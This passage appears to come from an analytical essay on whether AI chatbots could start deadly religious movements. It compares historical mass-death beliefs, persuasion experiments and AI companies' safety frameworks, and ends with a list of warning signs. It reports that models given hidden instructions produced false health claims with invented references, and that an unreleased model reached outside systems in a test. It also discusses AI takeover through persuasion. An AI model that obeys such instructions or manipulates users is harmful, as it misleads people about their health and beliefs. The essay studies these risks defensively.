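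Many Xhosa have blamed Grey instead. Peires reported in 1987 that most Xhosa thought he had tricked their ancestors. A 2025 opinion piece in Daily Maverick linked his arrival in 1854 to an outbreak of lungsickness soon afterwards, but the disease had arrived more than a year before him. There is also no good evidence that he arranged the prophecy.

Grey did exploit the famine. He shut down a private committee that was feeding the starving. By the end of 1857, nearly 30,000 Xhosa had registered to work in the Cape Colony. His government gave most of their remaining land to settlers and its own allies. The belief caused the famine, but a government that wanted to feed people could have prevented many of the deaths.

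### AIDS denialism in South Africa

The deaths in the Xhosa movement depended on tens of thousands of people believing in it. In South Africa around 2000, a false belief held by the president and a few of his ministers led to several times as many deaths.

AIDS denialism is the claim that HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, is harmless or does not exist. *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* (Smith, 2024) traces the movement to a 1987 article by Peter Duesberg, a respected molecular biologist at Berkeley. Most scientists ignored him, but sympathetic journalists paid attention. Christine Maggiore, another influential denialist, was an American who had tested positive for HIV. She urged pregnant women to refuse the drugs that protect babies from the virus. Her three-year-old daughter died of AIDS-related pneumonia in 2005, and Maggiore herself died in 2008.

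Thabo Mbeki encountered these ideas through people selling a supposed AIDS cure called Virodene. In 1997, when he was deputy president, two scientists told the South African cabinet that it cured AIDS. *Dangerous medicines* reports that it consisted of a toxic industrial solvent. The scientists brought patients, and the cabinet secretary was convinced: "they got this treatment, and then they were saved!" Mbeki shared his enthusiasm. According to *A socio-political history of South Africa's National Health Insurance*, Olga Visser, one of the promoters, and her husband later showed Mbeki a newspaper article in which a magistrate with no medical training repeated American denialist arguments.

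Mbeki became president in 1999 and announced that AZT, then the best-known HIV drug, was dangerous. In May 2000 he invited Duesberg and other denialists to debate with AIDS researchers. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS, but he did not change his mind. His motives are uncertain, but *Social Studies of Science and denialism* suggests that his opposition to colonialism may have mattered more than money, since he distrusted what Western experts said about Africans.

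The government restricted the use of nevirapine, a drug that its manufacturer had offered free to protect newborn babies. In 2002 it also held up a $72 million international grant for treatment in one province. The health minister recommended garlic, lemon juice and beetroot. Courts, activists and some provinces fought the policy, and the number of people on treatment began to rise in 2004.

### How researchers counted the lost lives

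Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, compared the treatment people received with the treatment South Africa could reasonably have provided. They assumed that a willing government could have treated 5% of the people who needed drugs in 2000 and 50% by 2005, as prices fell and foreign aid grew. They then multiplied each year's AIDS deaths by the difference between the share of people who could have been treated that year and the share who were.

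| Year | AIDS deaths | Share treated | Share the government could have treated | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 270,000 | 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |
| Total | | | | 334,300 |

In 2005, for example, the gap was 27 percentage points, and 27% of 320,000 is 86,400. The drugs would have given these people an estimated 6.7 more years on average, or 2.2 million years in total, but not a cure. By a similar calculation, about 35,000 babies caught HIV because their mothers did not get nevirapine.

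The total depends most on the assumption that the government could have reached 50% by 2005. It falls to 226,800 if the government could have reached only 40%, and rises to 503,300 at 70%. Neighbouring Botswana treated 85% and Namibia 71%, so 50% seems cautious. But both countries have far fewer people than South Africa, and a small programme may be easier to expand quickly.

The economist Nicoli Nattrass made a separate estimate by comparing South Africa with its Western Cape province, which defied Mbeki and provided the drugs. She calculated that the country could have prevented 343,000 deaths between 1999 and 2007 by treating people at the Western Cape's rate, according to AIDSTruth, a site that campaigned against denialism. The Western Cape was richer than most provinces and had better hospitals, so the others might not have matched its rate even under a supportive president. But if denialism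 caused only a tenth of the deaths in either estimate, the toll would still be over three times the threshold for mass death.

### Refusal of Covid-19 vaccines

*Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States* (Jia, Hanage and colleagues, 2023) estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated American adults between 30 May 2021 and 3 September 2022. During that period, any adult who wanted a vaccine could get one fairly easily.

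Jia and colleagues compared the weekly death rates of vaccinated and unvaccinated people of similar age. Suppose that in one week 50 of every million unvaccinated people in their sixties died of Covid-19, compared with five of every million vaccinated people. If two million people in that age group were unvaccinated, vaccination could have prevented 90 deaths. The researchers added up these preventable deaths for 30 states and cities, which gave 158,000, and then scaled the total up to the whole country.

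Vaccinated and unvaccinated people also differed in ways the data did not record, including their other illnesses, previous infections and willingness to avoid crowds. These differences could have made the estimate too high or too low. The estimate also leaves out people infected by the unvaccinated, which probably makes it too low.

The figure of 232,000 covers deaths among people who were not vaccinated, whatever their reason. Some were afraid of needles, had reacted badly to an earlier vaccine or could not easily take time off work. Others distrusted doctors because of how doctors had treated them before. Some who repeated false claims about the vaccine might have refused it even if they had never heard those claims.

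The Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023) estimated that 2.35 million Canadians delayed or refused vaccination between March and November 2021 because they thought Covid-19 was a hoax or exaggerated. If they had been vaccinated when they became eligible, about 2,800 fewer people would have died, according to CHEK News. The report's expert panel admitted that it is hard to prove that misinformation causes people to refuse vaccines, but judged that the evidence as a whole suggested it does.

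At the same rate per head, a country as large as the United States would have had about 24,000 such deaths. That many would count as mass death if one belief system had caused them, but doubts about Covid-19 vaccines came from many groups with little in common. Some thought the disease was harmless, and others thought it was a weapon. Evidently, a large death toll does not require a shared set of beliefs.

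### How much persuasion each case needed

The cattle-killing required the most persuasion because families had to destroy their own wealth and food, and their neighbours could see the consequences. Getting most people to do it took a promise of eternal life, a cattle plague, a king's support and threats from relatives. A chatbot could write the promise, but the other conditions are rare.

As in Mao's China, persuading the ruler was enough to cause great harm. Most patients could not get AIDS drugs without the government, whatever they themselves believed. But Mbeki's denialism could do so much damage only because an epidemic was already killing hundreds of thousands of people a year and a treatment had just become affordable.

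Vaccine refusal required many people to be persuaded, but they had to do almost nothing. Someone who refuses a vaccine only has to stay at home, breaks no law in most places and will probably survive. An argument that could never persuade someone to kill might therefore easily persuade them to miss a vaccination.

The harm per person is correspondingly small. The Canadian estimate implies about one death for every 840 people who delayed or refused vaccination. At that rate, 10,000 deaths would require about 8.4 million people to delay or refuse, which is less than 1% of the number of people who used ChatGPT weekly in early 2026. The rate comes from nine months of one pandemic and would be much higher for a deadlier disease.

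Small changes matter even more for very contagious diseases. Suppose one person with measles would infect 15 others if nobody were immune. If 96% of people are immune, each case infects 0.6 others on average and an outbreak dies out. If 92% are immune, each case infects 1.2 others and the outbreak grows. That difference of four percentage points would hardly be noticeable in an opinion poll.

Vaccination rates can fall much further than that without any AI. According to the Council of Canadian Academies, the share of girls in Denmark starting the HPV vaccine course fell from 92% to 42% after a television documentary and other reports about supposed side effects. The vaccine prevents cervical cancer, which usually takes decades to develop, so parents who refused it would see no harm for many years.

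### Whether chatbots raise or lower vaccine refusal

By early 2026, more than 200 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, according to OpenAI. Experiments suggest that chatbots can persuade people toward or away from a belief, depending mainly on what the chatbots are instructed to do.

Sehgal and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine to vaccinate their children. After a three-minute conversation, parents rated their intention to vaccinate 7 to 10 points higher on a 100-point scale than parents who had received no message. But reading ordinary public health material raised intentions at least as much, and fifteen days later only the chatbots' effect had faded. Intentions overstate what people do, and the experiment did not check whether any child got the vaccine.

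This is less encouraging than the experiments in which chatbots argued people out of conspiracy theories and much of the effect lasted two months. Someone who doubts a vaccine may be worried about their child rather than attached to a theory, and a list of facts may do little to ease that worry.

Modi and colleagues (2025) showed how easily someone could make a chatbot give false health information. They gave five leading models hidden instructions to answer questions on subjects such as vaccine safety and HIV with false information, in a scientific tone and with invented references. Of 100 answers, 88 were false. Four models complied every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 40% of the time. Companies have since replaced these models, but people can still misuse openly available models in this way. The researchers did not test whether anyone believed the answers.

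A chatbot can also do harm without any such instructions. In a case that doctors published in 2025, a 60-year-old American wanted to cut table salt out of his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced it with sodium bromide, which is poisonous in large amounts. Three months later he was in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not tell whether ChatGPT had recommended bromide as food or mentioned it for another use, such as cleaning.

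For now, ordinary chatbots probably reduce vaccine refusal slightly, because the main companies train them to follow medical evidence. The greater danger is that whoever controls a chatbot's instructions could use it to turn people against treatment. A government that shared Mbeki's views, for example, could make its official health chatbot tell patients that their medicine was poison. This would do much more harm where people can already get a medicine or vaccine and only have to decide whether to take it. It would have added little in South Africa, because the government could withhold the drugs.

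## Estimating the risk and testing AI systems for it

Nobody has the data to forecast how many people an AI-founded religion might kill. A rough calculation can still show which quantities matter most. The simplest one multiplies the steps between hearing a creed and killing for it:

deaths = people reached × share converted × share who stay × share willing to act × deaths per actor

Suppose a chatbot presents a creed to one billion people and converts one in 100,000. That gives 10,000 followers, about as many as Spiralism had at its estimated peak. If half of them stay, and one in 1,000 of those is willing to kill or die, that leaves five people who will act, and five deaths if each causes one. All these inputs are illustrative, and the share willing to act is little more than a guess.

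Reaching 10,000 deaths would take a 2,000-fold increase, which could come about in several ways.

| | Starting case | Many more converts | Far deadlier actors | Three inputs rise together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Share converted | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 7,900 |
| Share who stay | Half | Half | Half | Half |
| Share willing to act | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 79 |
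| Deaths per actor | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 12.6 |
| Deaths | 5 | 10,000 | 10,000 | About 10,000 |

Converting one person in 50 would mean 20 million converts, more than the Mormon church has after nearly two centuries. Killing 2,000 people each would take weapons far beyond anything Aum Shinrikyo used. The last column is more worrying because none of its numbers looks extreme. About one in six members of the Order of the Solar Temple died, a much larger share than the one in 79 in that column.

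The last column is more likely if the inputs tend to rise together. Suppose the guesses for conversion, willingness and deaths per actor each have a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The chance of 10,000 or more deaths is then about one in 1,200 if the three errors are independent, and about one in 28 if they always go in the same direction by the same amount. Both figures start from invented inputs, so neither is a forecast, but linking the errors in this way raises the chance about fortyfold.

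There are reasons to expect some link between this risk and other harms from AI. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argued that harms such as disinformation, unemployment and wider access to dangerous weapons could do far more damage together than separately. He claimed only that this was plausible enough to study, and he was not writing about religion. But people who have lost their jobs have more time for a new movement and less to lose by joining it, and better weapons would let each actor kill more people.

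### Where the formula fails

The formula treats each follower as a separate actor, so it gives the wrong answer when a believer controls a government. In South Africa, the believers who mattered were President Mbeki and a few ministers, whose policy caused an estimated 334,000 deaths. That is tens of thousands per actor, and the share of the public that agreed with them hardly affected the death toll.

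It also fails when people die because they have given up some protection, since nobody then has to be willing to kill. At the Canadian rate for Covid-19 vaccines, 10,000 people would die if 8.4 million delayed or refused vaccination. Causing that many deaths through violence would take more than twice as many converts, assuming each violent actor killed one person.

Nor can a fixed share of willing people describe violence in which each person waits until he expects enough others to join.

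### An estimate from past movements

Another approach skips the separate steps and asks how often new religious movements have led to mass death. At least seven since 1800 seem to qualify. Besides the Taiping and the Xhosa cattle-killing, they are:

- the Mahdist movement in Sudan, whose leader declared himself the promised redeemer of Islam in 1881
- Canudos, a settlement that grew up around a wandering preacher in Brazil and that the army destroyed in 1897
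- the Maji Maji rising of 1905 to 1907, in which a prophet in East Africa handed out water that was supposed to stop German bullets
- the Lord's Resistance Army, which began in Uganda in the 1980s
- Boko Haram, which began in Nigeria in the early 2000s

Common estimates put the deaths in each case above 10,000, though the movements' enemies did much of the killing, and most of the victims of Maji Maji died of hunger. A careful search would probably find more cases.

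The number of movements founded over the same period is much harder to establish. If 20,000 were founded and ten led to mass death, the rate is one in 2,000. The chance that at least one of *n* new movements leads to mass death is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^*n*, which is about 5% for 100 movements and 39% for 1,000.

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a movement. Scholars mostly know about groups that had members and lasted long enough for someone to notice them. The Architect, with its paying followers and its pilgrimage, would probably qualify, but Crustafarianism would not, because its members were software. If AI has produced five qualifying movements, the estimate is 0.25%. Counting every mystical chatbot persona as a separate religion would raise the estimate to near certainty, which is absurd.

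The seven movements also arose amid colonial conquest, civil conflict or weak government, and their followers had little in common with an isolated believer in a peaceful country. The rate should therefore be much lower for a creed confined to stable countries and higher for one that spreads where a state is already losing control, and people use chatbots in both kinds of place.

### Why a clean record of small sects proves little

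The six sects from Jonestown to Shakahola killed an average of about 370 people each. Including the Taiping war, with 20 million deaths, raises the average to nearly 2.9 million. Death tolls like these have what statisticians call a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but common enough for one to outweigh all the rest. Human height doesn't have a heavy tail, because nobody is ten times as tall as anybody else.

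Aaron Clauset's *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) measured the tail of the distribution of battle deaths in 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among the larger wars, the probability that battle deaths exceed *x* falls roughly in proportion to *x*^−0.53. A war ten times as large is therefore only about 3.4 times as rare, and a war that has passed 10,000 battle deaths has about a 9% chance of passing a million. Wars with between one and ten million deaths would kill about three times as many people in total as wars with between 100,000 and a million, despite being fewer.

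Clauset also asked whether the lack of very large wars since 1945 shows that the world has become more peaceful. He found that the lull would have to last another 100 to 140 years before researchers could statistically distinguish it from luck. In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (2016), Cirillo and Taleb studied two thousand years of wars, capping a war's possible death toll at the world's population. They concluded that the true average death toll is considerably higher than the historical average, because even a long record probably misses the deadliest wars that could happen.

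Nobody has fitted such a curve to the death tolls of sects, and there are too few deadly sects to try. If the tolls followed Clauset's curve, a sect that had killed 100 people would have about a 9% chance of eventually killing 10,000. Three of the six sects killed more than 100, and the chance that all three would kill fewer than 10,000 is about 76%. So even if the danger of a huge event were real, we would probably still see a record of small sects.

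A sect that kills only its own members can't kill more people than it has, which limits the possible death toll. The comparison with war fits movements that fight outsiders better, but the record of those movements depends on which groups are counted. Leaving out the Lord's Resistance Army and Boko Haram because they raised armies would exclude the kind of mass killing whose risk we are trying to estimate.

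### How AI differs from earlier founders

A human prophet may spend years gathering a first few followers, while a popular chatbot holds millions of conversations a day, any of which could start a creed. GPT-4o gave thousands of users similar doctrines because they were all talking to the same model, so their conversations were closer to one attempt repeated many times than to many independent ones. The repetition adds little danger if that attempt is harmless, but a harmful one does harm in many places at once.

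Talking to everyone directly also changes how persuasion works. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for treating the risk as new: a model can adjust its approach as the user replies, it can move someone over many conversations in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of what it writes. Hong Xiuquan, by contrast, depended on Feng Yunshan to win over followers Hong had never met. But Feng could also introduce converts to one another and organise them, and an ordinary chatbot does neither unless someone builds a system for it.

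If an AI model founds a religion, its developer can also change or withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But a developer cannot withdraw copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many different models. Open models handled about a third of the text on OpenRouter by late 2025. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, so open models probably have a smaller share among ordinary users.

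The danger is somewhat limited for now because the companies that own the chatbots with hundreds of millions of users can alter them, while a preacher with a private copy of a model has to find an audience for it. The risk would increase if a creed spread through a popular chatbot and its followers then moved to copies that nobody could switch off, as some Spiralists tried to do.

Rival AIs are another new restraint. A believer today can ask several chatbots whether a prophet's visions are genuine, while a God Worshipper in Guangxi had no outside expert to ask about Hong's. Experiments also show that a correction can undo a new belief quickly. But this protects only people who ask, and a leader could forbid other chatbots just as Mackenzie forbade schools and hospitals. The rival AIs may also have the same flaw, since models from different companies have drifted toward the same spiritual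 themes.

### OpenAI's changing rules

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too capable. In December 2023, OpenAI made persuasion one of the four risks it tracked, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The highest risk level was for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. A model could spread a deadly creed with much less persuasive ability. If it converted one user in 100,000, it would be far below that level but could still gain thousands of followers.

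OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed persuasion from the list in April of that year. To be tracked, a risk now had to meet five criteria:

1. There is a plausible path from the AI's ability to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. Tests can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe.
4. Nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
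5. The harm is immediate, or nothing can be done to prevent it once it is under way.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria, without saying which ones it failed, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning and continued to investigate influence operations. A slow-growing creed would have particular trouble meeting the last two criteria, because human prophets have founded deadly movements without AI, and a movement that takes ten years to turn violent gives people time to intervene. But the rule about immediate harm relies on someone noticing the danger in time, which is less likely once a company has stopped testing its models' ability to persuade.

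The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected at the time that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "Research Category", its label for risks that need more study before it can track them. It also rejected the general idea of defending only against dangers one can describe in detail. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

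New laws in California and the European Union led OpenAI to return to the subject a year later. In May 2026, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how it meets their requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and describes it in terms of influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It sets out levels of danger for the other three risks but not for manipulation. It calls OpenAI's approach to manipulation "exploratory" and explains that OpenAI favors monitoring after release over testing beforehand.

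Monitoring after release is the right way to detect a creed, but OpenAI's description could lead the company to look for coordination, and nobody coordinated Spiralism. The document's definition of severe harm also includes more than 50 deaths from "a single incident". A massacre like Jonestown would clearly count, but thousands of separate suicides over several years might not.

OpenAI was rewriting its main framework again in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The rewrite followed a cybersecurity test, unrelated to persuasion, in which an unreleased model reached outside systems.

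### Google DeepMind, the European Union and Shanghai

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind announced a threshold for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). A model crosses the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. A company representative told Axios that the tests include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

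These tests could provide useful early evidence that a model is unusually good at manipulating people, but they would not measure whether converts recruit their friends, because participants do not go on to form a group. In DeepMind's own experiments, a model's use of manipulative tactics also did not reliably predict how much people changed.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) kept the threshold in its April update and still labels it exploratory. The update added lower warning levels for some dangers, though not for manipulation, so that the company can respond sooner to less extreme harm. In deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the company may also consider how often related events have happened and how severe they were. Past events are a sensible guide to frequent misuse such as fraud, but when a risk is heavy-tailed, a history without severe events is weak evidence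 of safety. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, calls it an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on the company's internal judgement.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks, one of which is harmful manipulation. The code's description of this risk covers the manipulation of powerful decision-makers as well as large populations, so it includes cases like Mbeki's, which OpenAI's description does not mention. But each company chooses its own tests and danger levels, so whether it would detect a slow-growing creed depends on what it decides to look for.

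The Shanghai AI Laboratory measures how far a model can shift opinions in a dialogue. For the February 2026 edition of its risk report, Liu and colleagues had models try to persuade other models instead of people, and found that recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones. They also developed training that makes models harder to persuade, which cut the shift in opinion by up to 62%. This could help if creeds begin to pass between AI agents, but it would not protect human users. The team also found little sign that taking part in Moltbook made agents less safe.

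Britain's AI Security Institute comes closest to studying the slow effects that matter for a religion. Its *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarises dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. The institute has also tracked users of AI companions over time. Gausen reported in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that some wanted more of the AI's company while enjoying it less, a pattern that resembles addiction. Models with moderate relationship-seeking behaviour produced stronger attachment than models with either more or less of it. These findings are evidence about how a chatbot might keep followers, but not about what it could get them to do.

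### Whether mass persuasion is a likely route to catastrophe

Many sceptics think that people who worry about AI catastrophes should worry about something else. Anyone who wants to kill large numbers of people has quicker methods than founding a religion, and so does an AI that wants power. Even *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, which argues that an AI could take over a nation through human proxies, says the AI would probably find a faster way. Google DeepMind similarly reasons that the harm from manipulative models would come slowly and society could defend itself, so it does not recommend stricter security for them.

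Sceptics also doubt that anyone can become vastly better at persuasion than the best humans. A chess program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result, but a persuader gets slow and confusing feedback because people react unpredictably, learn from earlier attempts and resist when they notice someone trying to persuade them. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues against a friend who compared power to an efficient market, in which any easy advantage soon disappears.

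Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, replied that an AI could be dangerous without irresistible arguments or hypnosis if it were substantially better than the most gifted people at several kinds of influence. One of his examples was Muhammad's talent for building a religious movement. Another was the ability to change what people expect others to do, which can make a prediction come true.

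Linch conceded that professions that depend on persuasion have adopted AI at about the same rate as other office jobs, and much more slowly than programmers have. That would be odd if AI were already better at the work. He had also come to think it somewhat less likely that superhuman persuasion would arrive before AI could fully automate AI research. The disasters he described were AI takeover, widespread false beliefs and a lasting distortion of what people value, so his case supports worrying about AI persuasion in general much more than about a deadly new religion.

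Sceptics argue that a malicious person with advanced AI would choose a quicker weapon than persuasion, and they are probably right. But this argument applies only to someone who wants to cause deaths or seize power. Nobody planned Spiralism, and Mbeki probably thought he was protecting his people from dangerous drugs. The slowness of persuasion also helps only if authorities use the time to intervene. Kenyan officials received complaints about Mackenzie for about six years before the rescue at Shakahola. Most sects, however, do not end in mass deaths.

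### Warning signs

Experiments before a model's release are poorly suited to finding rare converts. If a model converts one person in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 participants for a 95% chance of including even one convert. With all of AISI's participants combined, the chance would be about 55%, and researchers might not recognise the convert.

Scanning individual conversations has a different problem. If ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users and 10,000 of them belong to a dangerous creed, a filter that wrongly flags one user in 1,000 will produce about 90 false alarms for every believer. It would also pry into the religious lives of people who have done nothing wrong. Strange doctrine is a poor warning sign in any case, since most groups with strange doctrines are peaceful. Changes in how followers live and organise are more informative:

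- Membership grows by a steady percentage each month even when use of the chatbot is flat, which suggests that followers are recruiting one another.
- Followers stay after the company changes or withdraws the model, especially if they move together to a copy that they control.
- They pool their money, cut off relatives, or move to a remote place.
- A person claims the sole right to interpret what the AI writes.
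- The doctrine begins to name enemies, set a date, or describe death as a passage to something better, or the group starts to rehearse dying.
- Parents stop feeding or treating their children because of the creed.
- A head of government or military commander treats a chatbot as an oracle and dismisses advisers who disagree with it.
- The group comes to believe that its purpose is about to fail, perhaps because police are investigating or a company has announced a shutdown.

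An AI company can see only some of these. It could check whether the same unusual instructions appear in many unconnected users' conversations, and whether they suddenly become more common after an update. Before withdrawing a model that people revere, it could check whether any group of them has begun to talk about dying when the model is withdrawn. It cannot see conversations with an open-weight model on someone's own computer, or what followers do when they meet.

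Relatives and former members are often the first to know that a group is dangerous, as they were at Jonestown and Shakahola. AI companies could give them a way to report a group that is using the company's model, but the police would have to act on the information.
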